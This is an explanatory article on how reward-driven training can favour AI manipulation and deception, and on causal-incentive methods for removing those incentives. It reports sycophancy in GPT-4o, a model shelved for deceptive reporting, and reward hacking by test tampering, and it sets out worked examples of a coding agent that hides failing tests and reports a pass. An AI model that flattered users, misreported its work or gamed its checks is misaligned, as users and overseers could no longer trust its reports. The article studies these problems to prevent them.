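# Training agents not to manipulate or deceive when doing so would earn reward

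## How earning reward can favour manipulation and deception

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often depends on what people click or whether they approve of the work. A system can then score higher by doing better work, but also by misleading or steering those people. For example, a chatbot may flatter the user who rates it, or a software agent may leave a failed step out of its report. The designer may not notice this unrequested behaviour because the score looks good. Research on this problem looks for ways to train systems so that misleading or steering people earns no reward.

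On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April its staff could see that the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and praised them when it should not have. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem, also lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the effects. Late that Sunday engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

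OpenAI's update combined several changes, to the handling of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The post-mortem describes no experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the shift towards sycophancy came from the ratings.

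OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other figures, in such tests. So the same kind of measure that probably helped cause the problem also helped clear the model for release.

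### Reward, return and policy

The agent is whatever takes the actions: a recommender that picks the next video, say, or a chatbot that writes an answer. Its policy is its rule for choosing. For each situation that the agent can observe, the policy gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. The reward is a number that the agent receives after acting, and an episode is one run of the task from beginning to end. Adding up the rewards of an episode gives the return:

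$$\text{return} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries out actions and adjusts the policy so that the expected return rises.

An agent that maximises total reward may accept less reward early on if influencing its users earns it more later. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the example of a content recommender that does well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to their existing tastes. As an invented illustration, suppose a news app earns one point per click over a ten-day episode. If it serves the user's present tastes, it gets 6 clicks a day, for a total of 60. If it pushes a single narrow subject, it gets only 4 clicks a day for the first three days, but the user's tastes then narrow and it gets 9 a day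 for the remaining seven, for a total of 75. A policy that maximises return will therefore push the narrow subject, although the reward counts only clicks.

Farquhar et al. say that an agent has a naive incentive to do whatever helps it maximise its reward as given, before anyone changes the training. The news app has a naive incentive to narrow its users' tastes. Researchers use the term reward hacking when an agent earns high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. Much reward hacking has nothing to do with people, such as when a program passes its tests by tampering with them. Manipulation and deception are the cases in which the agent earns reward by influencing someone's thinking.

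### Learning from people's judgments

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models take much of the reward from human judgment. In the usual process, as OpenAI describes it, developers start with a pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

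People cannot rate millions of responses by hand, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, on a smaller set of human choices between pairs of answers. It learns to predict which answer a person would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. The overseer is the person, model or fixed procedure that judges the answers. If the overseer cannot check whether an answer is true, it can reward only how good the answer looks, and training then selects for that.

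Most developers combine several signals, and the weights matter as much as the signals. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan (the figures are again invented). The primary signal rates a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal rates the frank answer at 0.4 and the flattering one at 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer leads by 0.3 − 0.8*w*. Training therefore favours the flattering answer once *w* passes 0.375. At lower weights the frank answer still wins, and the developer sees nothing wrong. OpenAI thinks something like this happened, though it published no weights.

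People show some preference for answers that agree with them, but a liking for hearing that they are right is too simple an explanation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three public collections of human choices by how far each answer agreed with the user. They then compared how often people chose the more agreeable of two answers with how often they chose the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in a collection from crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Agreement is also often the right response, and in many cases the preference for it was strongest when it was.

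The averages hide a sharp difference in cases where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The gap there was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. Thumbs ratings in a chat product are more like the Chatbot Arena votes, since in both cases ordinary users judge answers while using a chatbot. If that similarity holds, the thumbs ratings OpenAI added were the riskier kind of signal.

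Automated judges may also reward inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge whose grading instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a matching model whose judge was told to play down the same values. The effect was modest, and the experimenters had picked the values because they seemed likely to produce it. Values drawn at random pushed the result in both directions. The mechanism is plausible, but this experiment does not show how large the effect is in deployed systems.

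### Manipulation and deception in everyday terms

In the everyday sense, to deceive someone is to make them believe something false, or keep them believing it, in a way that serves one's own ends. Whether a machine can intend this is a hard question, but a definition based only on effects avoids it. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as deceptive when its output misleads someone, that person acts on the false belief, and the action furthers the system's objective. This definition also separates deception from hallucination. A chatbot that gets a date wrong has only made an error, because the reader's false belief does nothing to further its objective. A coding agent that reports a passing test it never ran has deceived its user if that report is what earns approval.

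To manipulate someone is to steer what they want, believe or do by exploiting a weakness instead of giving them good reasons. Manipulation doesn't require falsehood. The news app in the example above could show only accurate stories and still narrow its reader's tastes. A chatbot that stokes a user's anger because angry users rate it well is manipulating that user, even if everything it says is true. People disagree about the exact definitions of manipulation and deception, but these senses are enough to recognise cases of each.

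In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The improvement was partial at best. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report as finding the new models "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Such test results do not establish what in the training caused the behaviour.

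### Incentive, behaviour and disposition

People who discuss such cases often confuse an agent's incentives, behaviour and dispositions, each of which can exist without the others. An agent has an incentive to do whatever would earn reward. Its behaviour is what it does, and its dispositions are what it has learned to do and will keep doing even where that no longer earns reward.

If OpenAI's assessment is right, the incentive, the disposition and the behaviour can be distinguished within a few days of the GPT-4o case. When reinforcement learning for the update began, the incentive already existed because agreeable answers would score well under the new mix of signals, but the model was not yet any more agreeable than before. Training then gave it a disposition to agree, stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Over the weekend of 26 April, the released model flattered users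 even though its weights were now fixed and a thumbs-up did not change the copy that received it.

Sunday night's new system prompt changed the model's behaviour but not its disposition. Without the added instructions, the same model would presumably have gone back to flattering users. Monday's rollback removed the disposition by replacing the model. Neither repair changed the incentive, so if OpenAI had repeated the training with the same signals and weighting, it would have had good reason to expect another sycophantic model.

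This makes tests harder to interpret. An agent that behaves well may have nothing to gain from behaving badly, or it may not have found out how yet. Good behaviour from a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that a stronger agent with the same reward will also behave well. Removing an incentive partway through training does not by itself undo what the agent learned while it was there.

### Three kinds of remedy

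One can try to write a better reward. In its first statement, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest drawing raters from a more representative pool and checking before training that the data do not reward agreement where a user needs correcting. But somebody has to specify which beliefs and preferences a person ought to end up with, a task that Farquhar and colleagues call "unenviable". Leaving preferences out of the reward does not avoid this problem, because the news app's reward left them out and the app still earned more reward by changing them.

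Another approach is to detect the bad behaviour and penalise it. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat deception as a possible reason to block a release. Tests that only screen finished models catch what their designers thought to test for, which in April 2025 did not include sycophancy. If a detector's output is also fed back into the reward, the agent gains from whatever the detector misses, so training may teach it to deceive less visibly. Chen and colleagues expect such an arms race. They also make the much stronger claim that deception is impossible to remove without damaging a model's intelligence, which the GPT-4o rollback does not support.

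The remaining option is to change the training so that the behaviour no longer earns extra reward. In the news app's case, the designer could score each choice of story as though the user's tastes had developed as they would have anyway. Pushing the narrow subject would then earn 4 clicks a day for all ten days, a total of 40, compared with 60 for serving the user's existing tastes, so the app would gain nothing by narrowing them. This method doesn't require anyone to decide which tastes are good. It is hard to apply because the designer has to know the routes by which an action leads to reward and estimate a course of events that never took place.

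## Drawing the causal diagram and finding the incentives

To stop a harmful influence from earning reward, a designer first has to find the route by which it does so. A causal influence diagram shows these routes by drawing arrows between the agent's decisions, the variables they affect, and the reward. Analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do if training optimises it for a given objective. The designer can draw the diagram before training anything, because the main results require only the arrows, not measurements.

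### Nodes, arrows and functions

The diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, stands for the agent's choice. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, stands for a quantity the agent's training maximises. In reinforcement learning, the utility nodes are the rewards that make up the return. All other variables are chance nodes. An arrow from A to B means A directly influences B. The arrows must not form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

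An arrow from a variable into the decision node is an information link, which means the agent can observe that variable before it chooses. If a variable has no such link, the agent has to decide without seeing it.

Everitt and colleagues draw a causal diagram of a content recommender. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. The user starts with some original opinions, and the recommender observes only a model of them. The posts influence both the clicks and the user's later opinions, which also influence the clicks. The designers do not want the recommender to earn clicks by polarising its users.

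The arrows show only which variables depend on which. To calculate values, the model also needs a structural function for each chance and utility node. This function computes the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a noise term, which covers everything the diagram leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness. The decision node has no function until the agent's policy supplies one. An optimal policy maximizes expected return.

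Here is an invented example, a simpler relative of the news app above, in which the app shows a user only ten items. As before, it earns one point per click and can either serve the user's existing taste or push narrow content. Its choice affects the relevance of the items to the user and the predictability of the user, and both affect the clicks:

$$\text{clicks} = 10 \times (0.3 + 0.2 \times \text{relevance} + 0.4 \times \text{predictability})$$

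Serving the user's taste gives relevance 1 and predictability 0, which produces 5 clicks. Pushing narrow content gives relevance 0 and predictability 1, which produces 7, so the optimal policy pushes narrow content. The diagram has four nodes, with arrows from the choice to relevance and predictability, and from each of these to clicks.

### Following the effect of a decision along one route

The totals of 5 and 7 do not show which route produced the gain. Finding out requires changing one variable while leaving the rest of the model alone. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the structural function of *X* with the constant *x* and keeps every other function. The arrows into *X* then have no effect, while the arrows out of it work as before. Intervening differs from observing that *X* equals *x*. For example, a forecast of rain is evidence about the weather, but altering the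 forecast by hand does not change the weather.

$X_d$ is the value *X* would take if the decision were *d*, and $U_x$ is the return under do(*X* = *x*). The nested quantity $U_{X_d}$ is the return when *X* is held at the value it would have had under decision *d*, with the agent's actual decision in place everywhere else. This means *d* affects the return only through *X*.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who could put a lecture online. Putting it online might change the students' test results by lowering attendance, but also in other ways. The nested quantity is the test result if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell as much as if it had gone online.

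For the news app there are four combinations:

| Relevance as under | Predictability as under | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| existing taste | existing taste | 5 |
| narrow content | narrow content | 7 |
| narrow content | existing taste | 3 |
| existing taste | narrow content | 9 |

In the third row, the app pushes narrow content, but the user stays as unpredictable as they would be if the app had served their taste. Clicks fall from 7 to 3, so 4 of the 7 depend on making the user predictable. Narrow content loses 2 clicks because it is less relevant and gains 4 because it makes the user more predictable, so it leads by 2.

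The 3 is easy to compute here because the functions are invented. Nobody could observe it directly in real users, because no user both reads the narrow content and reacts as though they had read something else. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that experiments alone cannot measure such counterfactual quantities, and that estimating them requires further assumptions about how users behave.

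### The four incentive concepts

Everitt and colleagues define two concepts for what information an agent would use and two for what it would control. In a forum post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain them using the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn and wants green grass without wasting water. Before deciding, he sees the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived.

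A variable has value of information if the agent could get a higher expected return by observing it before deciding. Carey gives the example of a player who earns 1 point for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed. The player expects 0.5 points without seeing the coin and 1 point after seeing it, so the value of information is 0.5. For Mr Jones, the forecast and the weather have value of information, but the newspaper has none.

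To check this on a graph, we add an information link from the variable to the decision, then ask whether the variable could still carry information about the utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Information can travel along a path of arrows in either direction unless something blocks it. An observed variable blocks the path if it is the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C). A common effect (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless the agent observes it or something downstream of it. If every path between the variable and the utility is blocked, observing the variable cannot help the agent.

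There is a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that in at least some circumstances an intervention on the variable would change the decision even though the policy stays the same. A variable is a candidate if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) leads from it to the decision after the information links from useless observations are deleted. Mr Jones has a response incentive on the forecast and on the weather behind it. Designers may want such an incentive, for instance so that a system responds to its shutdown button.

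The results are not always obvious. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the example, race affects which school an applicant attends and the school affects the grade, but gender does not affect the grade. The graph therefore rules out a response incentive on gender, which the predictor sees, but allows one on race, which it sees only indirectly through the school. Hiding the school from the predictor removes the path from race.

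A variable has value of control if the agent could get a higher expected return by also choosing that variable's structural function. This is possible when the graph, with useless information links removed, has a directed path from the variable to a utility node. Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather. If the news app could set predictability to 1 while still serving the user's taste, it would get 9 clicks instead of 7, so control over predictability is worth 2 clicks.

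Value of control overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour, because it ignores what the agent is able to do. As Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. An instrumental control incentive covers only influence that the agent can exert through its decision. When the agent has observed *o*, there is one on *X* if, under every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision *d* gives

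$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. In other words, the return would change if *X* alone took the value it would have had under a different decision. The post by Everitt and colleagues offers another way to picture this. Imagine that the agent makes its decision in two copies, one that affects the world only through *X* and another that affects it in every other way. If the copy that works through *X* makes a difference to the return, there is an instrumental control incentive on *X*. Mr Jones has one on the grass but not on the weather, which his sprinkler cannot change.

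The news app has an instrumental control incentive on predictability, because clicks fall from 7 to 3 when predictability alone takes the value it would have under the other choice. It also has one on relevance, since the same test raises clicks from 7 to 9. A useful recommender has to earn reward by showing relevant items, so an instrumental control incentive is not a fault in itself. The designer still has to judge which variables are delicate state, meaning parts of the environment that deliberate influence could easily harm.

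### Why a path matters

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. *X* may itself be that utility node.

Suppose first that there is no such path. Then either the decision has no directed path to *X*, or *X* has none to any utility node. If the decision cannot influence *X*, then *X* has the same value whatever the agent decides, so $X_d = X$. If *X* cannot influence any utility node, setting *X* to any value leaves the return unchanged. Either way, $U_{X_d} = U$ for every choice of structural functions, so there is no incentive.

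Now suppose there is a path. The graph allows the incentive if at least one set of functions produces it. In one such set, the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The best decision is 1, which earns a return of 1. If *X* instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the rest of the path copies that 0 and the return drops to 0.

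A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. If the weight on predictability in the news app's formula were 0 instead of 0.4, someone might still draw the arrow from predictability to clicks, but the app would gain nothing by influencing predictability. The absence of a path is much stronger evidence because, if the diagram is correct, it rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are.

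This makes the criterion useful for design. In the recommender of Everitt and colleagues, only the clicks and the user's later opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility. The user's original opinions have value of control, but the agent can't have an instrumental control incentive over them because the posts come too late to affect them. The designer can therefore ignore the original opinions and focus on the path through the later ones. A path-specific objective excludes this path from what the agent is trained on but keeps the direct path from posts to clicks.

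An agent with an instrumental control incentive may not act on it in a harmful way. Suppose the weight on predictability is 0.1. Narrow content then gets 4 clicks and content that fits the user's existing taste gets 5, so the optimal policy serves the existing taste. The incentive on predictability remains, because a more predictable user would raise the clicks from 5 to 6 if nothing else changed. But the app can make the user more predictable only by showing narrow content, which loses more clicks through lower relevance than it gains through predictability. The optimal policy switches to narrow content once the weight passes 0.2, but the diagram is the same above and below that point. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

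A stricter concept, intent, separates the two versions of the app. Carey builds here on work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. The test compares the agent's policy with a worse alternative. If the alternative would do at least as well once it was guaranteed the same outcome for *X*, then influencing *X* was a reason for choosing the agent's policy. (With several variables, one looks for the smallest set that passes.)

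With the original weight of 0.4, the app chooses narrow content, which gets 7 clicks, over existing taste, which gets 5. If the policy of serving existing taste were guaranteed a predictability of 1, it would get 9. In this technical sense, the app intends to make its user predictable. With a weight of 0.1, the app serves existing taste for 5 clicks. Narrow content would get only 3 if predictability were held at 0, so the app does not intend to influence predictability. It does intend to influence relevance, because narrow content with a relevance of 1 would get 6. Intent and an instrumental control incentive have the same graphical criterion, so telling them apart requires the numbers.

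### More than one decision

These definitions cover a single decision, but a recommender makes many. A common workaround is to analyse one decision at a time and turn the others into chance nodes. The structural function for each later decision is the policy the analyst expects the agent to follow. The diagram then has only one decision, and its paths can run through later states of the user.

Suppose the invented app runs for two days. Today's choice affects the relevance of today's items, but it doesn't affect the user's predictability until tomorrow. Tomorrow the app is expected to serve the user's existing taste. Serving that taste today as well earns 5 clicks each day, for a total of 10. Pushing narrow content today earns 3 clicks today and 9 tomorrow, for a total of 12. If tomorrow's predictability stayed at 0, the total for narrow content would fall to 8. Narrow content earns more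 only because it makes the user more predictable tomorrow, so a diagram that showed only today would miss its advantage.

Whether an incentive exists can depend on the policy assumed for the other decisions. Carey uses the example of a combination lock that opens only if both digits are 9. If the agent's policy sets the first digit to 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second. If its policy sets the first digit to 8, the second digit makes no difference and the incentive disappears. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that exist under all optimal policies for the other decisions from those that exist under only some policies. If the graph lacks the relevant path when the other decisions are treated as chance nodes, neither kind of incentive can exist.

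Another approach treats the agent's entire policy as one large decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that this loses track of which decision an incentive belongs to, and that it works only when there is a single agent. Holding the other agents' policies fixed ignores the fact that those agents adapt. An opponent who learns that an agent has gained new information may become more cautious, which can leave the agent worse off than it was without the information.

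### Predictable side effects

An agent can also change a variable without gaining anything from the change. Carey gives the example of a recommender whose most persuasive videos happen to be the ones users already want to click on. Showing them changes users' opinions, but the recommender would get the same clicks if those opinions stayed the same. The concept of an instrumental control incentive does not cover side effects like this one.

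Carey therefore defines impact incentives. The definition requires choosing a reference policy, a measure of distance between values of the variable, and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on the variable if every optimal policy moves it, on average, further than the threshold from where the reference policy would have left it. The movement need not help to earn reward.

The graphical criterion is correspondingly weaker. It requires directed paths from the decision to both the variable and a utility node, but the variable need not lie on the path to the utility node. No policy can change a variable that the decision cannot influence. If the decision cannot influence any utility node, all policies are equally good, including the reference policy, so the agent has no incentive to depart from it. When both paths exist, the rewarded choice may also change the variable.

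Suppose narrow content also makes the news app's user angrier, and anger has no effect on clicks. No path runs from the decision through anger to the clicks, so there is no instrumental control incentive on anger. The optimal policy still pushes narrow content and so angers the user, while a reference policy of serving the user's existing taste would not. A designer who looked only for instrumental control incentives would miss this harm.

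One response is an impact measure, a penalty that grows as the variable moves away from its reference value. As Carey observes, such a penalty creates an instrumental control incentive where there may have been none, because the agent now earns reward by keeping the variable in place. The designer may want this, as in Carey's example of a recommender that actively protects its users from extremist content made by other people. But the same penalty could lead the recommender to work against new interests that users discover for themselves.

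### Wrong diagrams and awkward cases

The criterion is only as reliable as the diagram it is applied to. Everitt and colleagues say that one must know the causal relationships between the variables, and that the diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. An incorrect extra arrow may raise a false alarm, but a missing arrow is worse because it can make a harmful incentive look impossible.

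Their own redesign of the recommender shows how easily this could happen. They propose replacing real clicks in the reward with clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. In the diagram, the user's later opinions then no longer influence the reward. But if the preference model has learned from users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, those changes affect its predictions, and the diagram is missing an arrow. Everitt and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered by itself.

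Their general reply is that designers often know the causal relationships because they chose them. This is convincing for the reward, since a designer can read in the code what it depends on, but less convincing for arrows that pass through people, such as the effect of a month of posts on someone's opinions. Doing without a diagram would not avoid this difficulty. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and colleagues that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions, and a diagram at least makes those assumptions easy to inspect.

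A diagram's variables can also be too coarse. If a designer drew the news app with a single "user response" node in place of relevance and predictability, they could use the criterion to correctly find a path through it, but they could not tell the wanted influence from the unwanted one. Cutting the path would remove both.

The result also depends on which part of a system one draws as the agent. Carey shows this with Q-learning, which learns to predict the reward from each available action and picks the action with the highest prediction. If the agent is the whole learner, its action influences the next state, which influences the reward, so the criterion allows an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest prediction, its utility is the prediction, which depends on the present state and the action. The next state is no longer on the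 path from action to utility, and any influence on it counts as a side effect. Yet the program is the same in both diagrams, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem in their post with actor-critic systems, in which one component chooses actions and another learns to score them. The component that chooses actions behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world, but it does not meet the definition. They reply that the single-decision criterion is appropriate when no other part of the system adapts to the intervention. The scoring component does adapt, because it keeps learning from the rewards. Carey hopes that more basic causal assumptions could settle which variables to draw as decisions, but concedes that the answer would still depend on how one divides up the system.

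The definitions also assume an optimal policy, which real agents rarely have. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, and that it assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. A weak agent may miss an incentive, and an agent may keep a learned disposition after the incentive for it has gone. But if no path runs through a variable to the reward, even an imperfect agent can't earn reward by changing that variable, because the proof that the return stays the same holds for any policy. The agent may still change the variable for other reasons.

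It is less clear how to draw a causal diagram of a language model's training. In their tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) sketch a system that learns from human feedback. Their diagrams include the network's internal workings and behaviour, people's preferences and the feedback, and they mark instrumental control incentives as a warning of manipulation. The slides report no test on a trained model. The Causal Incentives Working Group, to which all three belong, lists a paper that illustrates a formal definition of deception with language-model experiments. Most of the theory, however, concerns much simpler systems.

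If people rate each answer during training, the answer influences what the rater believes, the belief influences the rating, and the rating is the reward. The criterion detects this path through the rater's belief. But when a reward model supplies the score, no person reads the answer during training, so a literal diagram has no path through anyone's belief. The criterion would then rule out an instrumental control incentive on beliefs, even though a reward model that learned from misled raters may still give misleading answers a high score. As with Q-learning, the risk now comes from a learned prediction. To show that risk in the diagram, the designer has to draw the score as the human rating it replaces, with the rater's belief on the path.

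## Deciding which influence is unsafe

A causal diagram can show that an agent gains by changing what a person believes or wants. That gain alone does not make the influence wrong, since a good tutor also gains when students change their beliefs. Somebody has to decide which influences training should stop rewarding, and that requires an account of deception and manipulation that applies to machines.

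### A behavioural definition of deception

Ward, Everitt, Belardinelli and Toni proposed such an account of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it for a signaller S, a target T and a proposition φ, which is a claim that is either true or false. S deceives T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
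2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention here refer only to behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome if some alternative policy would be just as good for it if that outcome were certain anyway, which is close to the test for intention described earlier.

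Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a simple game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak S. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S defends because this earns it 2 points, while retreating would lead T to attack and leave S with 1.

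A weak S deceives T in this game. T holds back, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong. S intends T to hold back, because a weak S would rather retreat and collect 3 points if T were certain to hold back. S does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it observed that it was strong or weak. For the same reason, it does not believe that it is weak, but the definition requires only that S lack the belief that it causes T to have. A chatbot that says whatever wins approval can therefore deceive its user even if it has no view on what is true.

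Suppose a coding agent earns reward when a user approves its work, and the user approves only programs that pass every test. The agent sees a test fail, hides the log and reports a pass. This lie meets all three conditions. The user would have rejected the program after seeing the failure, the agent would have had no reason to lie if approval were certain, and it would have shown the log after a real pass.

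Suppose the agent skips the test that would have failed and truthfully reports that every test it ran passed. This is still deception, because the conditions concern what the user believes, not whether the agent's words are true. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives a similar example of someone who keeps another person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

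An honest mistake is not deception. If a broken tool shows that a faulty program passed its tests, the agent's report misleads the user, but the agent believes it too, provided it would have reported a failure had it seen one. An agent that reports success whatever it sees does not believe its report in the behavioural sense, so the same report from that agent is deceptive. A single report is not enough to tell the two agents apart, so a tester has to find out what each does when a test visibly fails.

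A false belief that arises as a side effect does not count either. Suppose an agent tidies a folder by moving an old data file, and the user concludes that the data are lost and restores a backup. The agent gains nothing from the restoration. It would still tidy the folder if the user were going to restore the backup regardless, so it did not intend to cause the user's decision.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) defend this treatment of side effects in *The Reasons that Agents Act* with the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car with it. Bob would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would lead to both. This definition leaves out what lawyers call indirect intent,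 which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends.

An earlier definition, from Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), is broader. It leaves out belief and intention, and compares how the target behaved with how it would have behaved if it had observed the truth. In one of their examples, an AI deceives a human as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions. They suggest that such a high standard may suit safety-critical uses. But removing an incentive only stops an agent from trying to cause a false belief, so the 2023 definition is closer to what a change in incentives can achieve.

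Oddly, the 2023 conditions can count someone as a deceiver even if he did nothing to create the false belief. For example, a car buyer might assume, without any prompting, that a car has never crashed. The seller knows that it has, and cuts the price to close the sale. He meets the conditions because he intends the purchase and does not share the buyer's false belief, which matters to her decision. People disagree about whether such silence is deception. An agent held to this standard would have to correct a person's relevant false beliefs before influencing their decision.

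The behavioural approach also assumes a very capable agent. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues show that their behavioural test for intention agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs and goals if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it still finds the best policy after someone changes its environment. A language model may fail to adapt to such a change because it is not good enough at the task, and a tester could misread its intentions as a result.

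### Manipulation and the dispute over covertness

Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They describe incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four features that a definition of manipulation might include, but do not settle on one definition.

Manipulation can occur without an incentive, since a language model may copy it from novels or internet text. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add intent as a criterion to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. They say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This criterion excludes a harmful action that the system tries once at random, but researchers do not agree on how to measure intent.

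Harm is no easier to define. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations by exploiting people's inertia, and some would call this beneficial manipulation. Others would say that bypassing someone's judgment is itself a harm. Under one account that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this account requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Her condition before the action is a poor substitute, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when they learn from the news.

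Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They classify influence that people know about as persuasion if people meaningfully assent to it and as coercion if they do not, which leaves manipulation to cover influence that people do not know about.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, disagree, holding that a person can be manipulated even while aware of the manipulation and how it works. The definition of coercion that Carroll, Chan and colleagues use supports this view, because it requires the coercer to leave only one acceptable choice. A gambler may know exactly how a slot machine keeps him playing, wish it didn't, and play on. He is not persuaded, because he does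 not assent, nor is he coerced, because he could acceptably walk away. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position, treating covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) judges influence by whether it mainly serves the system or its designer instead of the user's considered interests. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) identifies manipulation by its hiddenness and treats whether it is wrong as a separate question. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) classes manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty,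 transparency and autonomy.

The choice of definition affects the remedy. If manipulation must be covert, the news app from the earlier examples would no longer count as manipulative once it displayed a notice that it narrows people's tastes to get more clicks. But training would still favour narrow content unless the notice changed the user's behaviour. Removing the reward for narrowing tastes works whether or not the user knows about the narrowing.

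### Delicate state and stability

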